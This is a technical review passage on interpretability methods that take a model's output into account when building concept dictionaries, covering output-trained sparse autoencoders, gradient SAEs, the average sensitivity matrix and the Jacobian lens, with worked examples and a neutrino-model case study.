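The short fine-tune removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in loss caused by the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat an SAE trained on both terms from the start when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, but did worse with 20. It took about half the time. Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone. The model's loss was almost the same, but the reconstruction error was much higher, so there was little reason to drop the reconstruction term.

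A very small, rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement. Other adjustments, such as adding a small linear layer after the SAE, also helped, but combining them with fine-tuning added little. Karvonen concluded that SAEs trained on reconstruction share a simple error that several methods can correct. If so, much of the fall in loss may come from correcting existing latents rather than from finding features the dictionary had missed.

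Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the SAE unchanged and adapted the language model to it. They added small matrices to the model's weights and trained them to reduce the KL divergence from the original model's output. This removed 30 to 55 per cent of the increase in loss from inserting the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, training took 12 hours to reach a loss that an end-to-end SAE needed 243 hours to reach. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss.

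Chen and colleagues' approach is less useful for explanation because the dictionary describes a modified model. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE instead worked slightly better, and it leaves the original model unchanged.

A more recent method passes information about the output backwards through the layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) first train a dictionary at each layer to predict the next layer's activation, then fine-tune the dictionaries in reverse order. The last dictionary learns to match the model's output, and each earlier one learns to predict the codes of the dictionary after it. Only the last dictionary trains directly on the output, so the earlier ones preserve what matters to the output only to the extent that the later codes contain it.

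Across eight language models, the average KL divergence was 0.048, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs, and training took less than half as long. The end-to-end SAE did better on one model. The shorter training time is therefore a clearer advantage than the modest gain in accuracy.

### Turning a measure into a target

Before end-to-end training, researchers often judged an SAE by how much it raised the model's loss. End-to-end training optimizes nearly the same quantity, so by Goodhart's law an SAE could learn to score well without becoming a better explanation.

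Braun and colleagues answered that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it is better to optimise for that directly than to optimise for something else and hope that performance follows. This is a good reason to prefer the KL divergence to reconstruction error as a training target. But it doesn't show that the KL divergence is still independent evidence of quality once the dictionary has been trained to minimise it, and the example of the dog shows how it can fail as evidence.

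Tests that played no part in the training are more informative. Karvonen ran several from SAEBench. SAEs trained on the output from the beginning scored notably lower than the others on several of these tests, even though their effect on the model's loss was similar. One of these tests measures whether an SAE can be used to change one fact in the model's output without changing related ones. Fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at changing single facts and at recognising concepts from a few latents, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Its effects on TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent.

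These results support the Goodhart objection but aren't conclusive. Karvonen points out that end-to-end SAEs might represent the model's real computation more faithfully in units that are harder for people to recognise, and many of the tests give higher scores to recognisable concepts. Training on unshuffled text might also have lowered the scores, although using much larger batches during fine-tuning made little difference.

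### One dictionary for many outputs

The best argument for ordinary reconstruction is that researchers can use the same dictionary to study many outputs. In the grass and muzzle example, the logit for "St Bernard" was 5 × muzzle. A one-concept dictionary trained to preserve this logit keeps muzzle and discards grass. If a researcher later uses it to explain a second logit, for "golf ball", which is 5 × grass, the dictionary loses all of that logit's variation, a mean squared error of 25 × 9 = 225. A one-concept dictionary trained to reconstruct activations would have kept grass and preserved the "golf ball" logit perfectly.

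FACE and end-to-end SAEs are less narrow than this, because the KL divergence covers every class or every possible next token, but only on the inputs used for training. FACE trains on images of a single class, so its training does little to preserve a concept that matters only for other images. An SAE trained on web text may similarly lose features that the model needs for an unusual task. A dictionary trained for reconstruction also has limited capacity, but it doesn't discard a direction merely because the output didn't depend on it in the training data. Reconstruction is also the natural objective for finding out what an activation contains, including information that the model doesn't use.

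In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) tried to preserve many possible readouts at once. Each readout is a ridge regression, a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights. For each of many random targets, the method fits one predictor on the original activations and another on the rebuilt ones, then measures how much their predictions differ. Training minimises this difference together with the reconstruction error.

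The effect is easiest to see without sparsity, when the dictionary simply keeps a fixed number of components. Leaving out a component with variance s adds s to the reconstruction error, but adds

(s/(s + ρ))²

to the difference between predictions, where ρ is the ridge penalty. With ρ = 1, the cost of omitting grass is 0.81 and the cost of omitting muzzle is 0.25. Grass still comes first, as it does in PCA, but its cost is now about three times that of muzzle instead of nine times. If the researcher gives targets that depend on muzzle more than 3.24 times as much weight, the dictionary keeps muzzle instead.

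On GPT-2 Small, the method reduced the difference between predictions by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent compared with ordinary SAEs, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The KL divergence on ordinary text also fell slightly, by 1 to 3 per cent. But on the task of completing a sentence with the correct name, which requires the model to tell "Mary" from "John", accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. Preserving many readouts on average did not preserve this behaviour. Deshpande also stresses that the method refits its predictors to the reconstructions, whereas the model's own readout is fixed.

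### Importance scores after output-based training

A dictionary that preserves the model's output still needs importance scores, because different concepts matter to different outputs. Suppose a dictionary contains both grass and muzzle and preserves both logits in the example above. Removing muzzle causes a mean squared change of 25 in the logit for "St Bernard" and none in the logit for "golf ball". Removing grass causes no change in the "St Bernard" logit and a mean squared change of 225 in the "golf ball" logit. The KL divergence combines all outputs and inputs into one number, so a low value can't show which concept supports which class.

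The dictionary may also contain concepts that no output depends on. FACE keeps the reconstruction term, so a grass concept can still lower its loss even if grass has no effect on any prediction. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues are less likely to learn such concepts, because the penalty on the sum of the codes discourages latents that don't improve the output. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so a latent with almost no effect on the output may be one of the k active latents.

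For these reasons, the researchers still score concepts after training on the output. Bhusal and colleagues calculate Sobol indices for the concepts that FACE finds. Kaneko and colleagues remove between one and eight of the most active latents at a layer and measure the increase in KL divergence, which averaged 0.216 for their method and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs. That test shows that the most active latents matter to the output as a whole, but explaining why the model preferred a particular word would require measuring their effects on that word.

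The scores still depend on the choice of directions. The KL term can't determine that choice, because the original and rotated versions of the grass and muzzle dictionary preserve every output equally well.

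## Using gradients to choose concept directions

Besides output-based training, researchers can use gradients to take the readout into account when building a dictionary. Gradients measure how sensitive the readout is to each direction, and researchers can use them to choose which latents an SAE keeps or to calculate the concept vectors themselves.

### Gradient sparse autoencoders

Olmo and colleagues, whose experiments showed that a disturbance's length is a poor guide to its effect, changed how a TopK SAE selects its latents. Instead of the k largest coefficients, their gradient SAE keeps the k latents with the largest values of

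zᵢ(1 + β|vᵢ · ∇L|),

where zᵢ is the latent's coefficient before selection, ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss at the activation, and β is a weight. The product zᵢ|vᵢ · ∇L| estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. The gradient affects only which latents the SAE keeps, not their coefficients.

In the St Bernard example, the codes were 4 for grass, 1.5 for muzzle, 1 for coat and 0.1 for snow. An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 2 would keep grass and muzzle. Suppose the slopes (0.1, 2, 1.2 and 3) were slopes of the loss. With β = 10, the values used for selection would be 8, 31.5, 13 and 3.1, so a gradient SAE would keep muzzle and coat.

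The training loss is still the reconstruction error, because Olmo and colleagues found that including gradients in the loss tends to be unstable and computationally intensive. The selection rule affects the dictionary indirectly, because a latent it leaves out does not contribute to the reconstruction and gets no update from that activation. Training therefore mostly updates latents with a high estimated effect.

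Using gradients to choose concepts can make reconstruction worse. Dropping grass in the example raises the reconstruction error from 1.01 to 16.01, and training could lower it again by turning the muzzle and coat vectors partly towards grass. Olmo and colleagues found that when β was too large, both the reconstruction and the model's loss got worse. They used β = 10⁵, but the average slope along a latent was only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the gradient term was typically two or three times as large as the coefficient.

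Most of the tests used layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. For a given number of active latents, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less. They also had fewer dead latents (those that never become active over several batches of data) than TopK SAEs. With 32 active latents, the share of dead latents was 0.34 for gradient SAEs, 0.43 for TopK SAEs and 0.29 for end-to-end SAEs.

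The comparison of losses is not quite even, because a gradient SAE selects latents using information that a TopK SAE doesn't have: the gradient of the loss depends on which token came next. Using the gradient also makes the code for an activation depend on more than the activation, and computing the code requires running the rest of the model forwards and backwards.

The steering test avoids this problem because it uses only the concept vectors. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues listed the tokens that its vector would promote most if it acted on the output directly. They then added the vector, at a fixed length, to activations from unrelated texts. On average, the vectors from gradient SAEs increased the probability of their listed tokens more than five times as much as those from TopK SAEs and affected other tokens less. The strongest latents of the two types were about equally effective.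 The averages differed because gradient SAEs had fewer latents with almost no effect.

Three people who rated latents without knowing their source found the two types similarly easy to interpret. However, the concept vectors in gradient SAEs were more similar to one another, and the most similar ones pointed in directions to which the loss was especially sensitive. The SAE may therefore be splitting influential features into several latents. All the tests used GPT-2 family models, and the steering tests measured only single-token probabilities, so it is unclear whether the advantage would carry over to larger models or broader changes in behaviour.

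### The average sensitivity matrix

Gradients can also define directions without an SAE. The output error from a small residual δ is approximately δᵀJᵀJδ, where J is the Jacobian. Averaging over inputs gives one matrix for the whole dataset,

M = E[JᵀJ].

For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared change in the output divided by the squared length of a small step along v. The leading eigenvector of M maximizes this quantity, and each later eigenvector maximizes it among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

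Computing J exactly takes one backward pass for each output, which is slow when there are thousands of outputs. A faster method is to draw a vector r of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one for each output, and run a single backward pass from the sum of the outputs weighted by r, which gives q = Jᵀr. The average of qqᵀ over many draws approaches JᵀJ, because the expected value of rrᵀ is the identity matrix.

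Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used this method on DINOv2-S, a vision model, to measure how different two images look to people. The calculation required only 100 unlabelled photographs, with four crops of each and eight random draws per crop, and took 35 seconds. In an early layer with 384 dimensions, the leading 64 eigenvectors accounted for 76.5 per cent of the total sensitivity, compared with the 16.7 per cent expected if sensitivity were spread evenly.

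Comparing images along these 64 directions alone raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.784 to 0.850 on a standard set of distorted photographs. In one example, compression artefacts and colour noise changed the pixels by similar amounts, but people found the noise much less damaging. The 64 directions contained 14.3 per cent of the squared change in the activations for compression, but only 6.4 per cent for noise. The matrix therefore distinguished which changes matter to people, although Saini and colleagues did not test whether the individual directions correspond to concepts people can name.

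PCA instead uses the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, so it ranks directions by variance, while M ranks them by sensitivity. The damage from leaving out a direction depends on the product of the two. Suppose an activation contains three uncorrelated features, each affecting a separate output.

| Feature | Variance | Squared slope | Variance × squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
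| Muzzle | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Snow | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

PCA would rank grass first and M would rank snow first, but leaving out muzzle would cause the largest output error. For a linear readout, researchers could combine the two methods by multiplying the activations by M^½ before applying PCA. This ranks directions by the values in the last column and gives the lowest possible squared output error for a given number of components.

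M also shares a weakness with PCA. Its eigenvectors must be orthogonal and may mix several concepts. With a linear readout and a single class score w·a, M has only one eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, and it points along w. If both muzzle and coat affect the score, this eigenvector combines them.

### Sensitivity directions in a neutrino model

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, compared all three kinds of direction in one network, PolarBERT. The network processes events from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from particles such as neutrinos. It summarises each event in an activation of 256 numbers, and a readout uses this activation to estimate the direction the neutrino came from.

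An SAE with 1,024 latents, trained on these activations, reconstructed them accurately. Replacing the activations with its reconstructions changed the estimated direction by an average of only 0.65 degrees, whereas replacing every activation with the average one changed it by 56 degrees. One latent responded to bright, low-noise events and separated them from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.911. The tenth principal component captured a similar property, with an AUROC of 0.846 on the same test.

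The readout hardly used this latent. Removing it raised the error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated latents (0.024 degrees). Removing whole groups of latents related to brightness and noise also had almost no effect in most of the trained SAEs, so these were unused concepts in the sense described earlier.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues computed exact Jacobians for 8,000 events and averaged JᵀJ to find what the readout responded to. The leading eigenvector of this average accounted for 98 per cent of the total sensitivity on a separate set of events. Recalculating the eigenvector from those events rotated it by only 5.6 degrees.

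This direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.15 with any of the latents the researchers had validated as physical concepts, and at most about 0.1 with linear probes for quantities such as total light and noise. Its similarity to the first two principal components was much higher, at 0.62 and 0.52, so about two-thirds of its squared length lay in their plane (0.62² + 0.52² = 0.65). High variance was a better guide to what this readout used than the interpretable latents were, but they could not give the direction a simple physical meaning.

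The 98 per cent figure is also misleading about individual events. For the median event, the direction accounted for none of the readout's sensitivity, and the mean across events was only 14.9 per cent. This can happen because M averages squared slopes. Suppose 99 events have a slope of 1 along one direction, and one event has a slope of 100 along another. The average squared slopes are 0.99 and 100, so the second direction accounts for 99 per cent of the total sensitivity but matters to only one event. Scaling each Jacobian to the same size before averaging would give every event equal weight, but it would also amplify Jacobians that are close to zero and may be mostly noise.

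### The Jacobian lens

M measures how much a direction affects the output but not which output it favours. The Jacobian lens gives each direction a label by connecting it to a token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (2026). As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method first averages the Jacobian from layer l to the final layer:

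J̄ = E[∂a⁽ᴸ⁾ₛ / ∂a⁽ˡ⁾ₜ].

Here a⁽ˡ⁾ₜ is the activation at position t, and a⁽ᴸ⁾ₛ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers many prompts and pairs of positions. Combining J̄ with the unembedding matrix, which turns final activations into logits, gives a direction for every token w in the vocabulary:

d_w = J̄ᵀu_w,

where u_w is the row of the unembedding matrix for that token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also includes the fixed scaling factors from the model's final normalisation. A large inner product between an activation and d_w means that, on average across contexts, an activation like this one makes the model more likely to produce w now or later. Direct logit attribution, described earlier, counts only the part of this effect that bypasses the later layers.

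The token directions form a dictionary whose concepts already have names. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes how Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation as a non-negative sum of at most 25 of these directions. Matching pursuit can find such a sum by picking the direction with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating on what remains. The concept vectors come from the readout's sensitivity, but the codes still depend on how well those vectors fit the activation, so a large code doesn't show that the token mattered to a particular prediction.

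The lens works best in the middle of a model, between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its results are noisy in earlier layers and mostly repeat the coming output in later ones. According to Barez and colleagues, it is useful for studying intermediate steps in reasoning, and researchers can also steer a model with the token directions. Its results can be ambiguous because many concepts take more than one token. If the lens shows "photo", the concept could be photoperiodism or something else that starts with the same letters.

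### What the average Jacobian represents

The Jacobian lens averages slopes, which can cancel when they have opposite signs. M avoids this by averaging squares. If a direction raises the logit for "apple" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, but its average squared effect is 4.

There is still a good argument for averaging. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score. A small step along d_w therefore raises a token's average score across contexts more than a step of the same size in any other direction, though d_w may be a poor choice in any particular context.

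Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, asked when the lens is also the best linear prediction of the model's later activations. If y is the average final activation at the current and later positions, the least-squares prediction of y from a has the slope

Cov(y, a) Cov(a)⁻¹.

They showed that the average Jacobian equals this slope if the activations follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, the two can differ greatly. Suppose a one-dimensional activation is always close to −1 or 1, and the output switches from 0 to 1 halfway between them. The output's derivative is zero at every activation that occurs, so the average Jacobian is zero, but the least-squares line has a slope of 0.5.

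In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that activations in language models are far from normally distributed, since a few values can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues had already derived a formula for the error that arises when activations aren't normally distributed. On the language model Qwen3-8B, they found that both this error and the error from treating the later layers as linear shrank towards the final layer. This may explain why the lens works poorly in early layers.

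Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominated the average, much as a minority of events dominated M in the neutrino model. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. They rebuilt the lens from only the pairs with the largest Jacobians and counted the layer and position combinations where a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The average over six tasks was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the top 20 per cent and 16.5 with the top 1 per cent. Discarding weak pairs therefore raised the average, but discarding too many lowered it. The test covered only one model, and the gain did not appear in every task.

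Ostrow and colleagues explained more exactly which directions survive the averaging. For a unit vector v,

‖J̄v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

The first factor is the average size of v's effect on the final activations. The second, lag coherence, is 1 if the effect is the same at every later position and falls towards 0 if effects at different positions cancel. The third, context coherence, measures agreement between contexts in the same way.

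A latent that helps the model copy an earlier word might always have an effect of size 2, but in perpendicular directions for 100 different words. Its context coherence would then be 1/√100, or 0.1, and its average effect would have size 0.2. A latent that always pushes the output by 0.3 in the same direction would rank higher, although its effect is much smaller in every context. The lens therefore favours stable influences, such as a document's topic, over those that depend on the wording of a prompt.

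None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues proved that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the variance. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the sparse sums of token directions account for at most 10 per cent of the activation variance.

Ostrow and colleagues also tested the theory on small transformers trained to predict sequences with three hidden states. For some of these states, a separate signal determined whether the sequence showed the state's true value or its opposite. When both cases were equally common, the theory predicted an average effect of zero, even though the best possible predictor uses the state. In the trained transformers, the effects cancelled much less completely, but the lens still ranked the three states in the predicted order.

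Two other results suggest that cancellation matters in full-sized models. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) found that in middle and later layers, averaging cancels much of the sensitivity along the directions in which real activations vary, so the lens relies heavily on how the model would respond to activations it doesn't normally produce. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) used probes to test whether the part of an activation that the token directions capture shows which word fills which role in a sentence. The probes usually did worse on this part than on a random subspace of the same size. A list of tokens such as "dog", "man" and "bite" may therefore leave out who bit whom, although a probe can't show whether the model uses that information in its answer.

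### Flat slopes and information not in use

Averaging can introduce error, but the slope at a single activation can also be misleading. It only measures the effect of small changes. In the neutrino model, small changes to the activation in most directions barely affected the readout for most events, yet replacing the whole activation with the average one changed the estimated direction by 56 degrees.

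Gradient SAEs face a version of this problem whenever a language model is confident and correct. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it falls from 0.5 when p is 50 per cent to 0.01 when p is 99 per cent. With β fixed, the gradient term almost disappears for these predictions, and the SAE selects latents much as an ordinary TopK SAE would. Using the slope of a logit instead of the loss would avoid this particular problem. Integrated gradients would also detect the effects of larger changes, but would need several backward passes for each activation. Olmo and colleagues considered favouring directions with large higher-order derivatives, but knew of no efficient way to do so.

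Like a dictionary trained to preserve one output, a dictionary based on sensitivity tends to leave out information that only other outputs depend on. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues showed why this can matter by training a second readout on the same frozen activations to predict the size of the error in the estimated direction. Removing the latent for bright, low-noise events had made no difference to the first readout, but it raised the error predicted by the second by about 36 per cent (measured as one degree plus the error). The median error was 3.2 degrees for the 20 per cent of events with the lowest predicted error, compared with 20.2 degrees when the same share was selected by total light, the best single measurement from the detector.

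Dictionaries trained to preserve only the first readout's output contained no latent that could distinguish bright, low-noise events. The best AUROC was about 0.53, close to chance. When the loss also included reconstruction error, the dictionaries did contain such latents, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.88, but the first readout still didn't use them.
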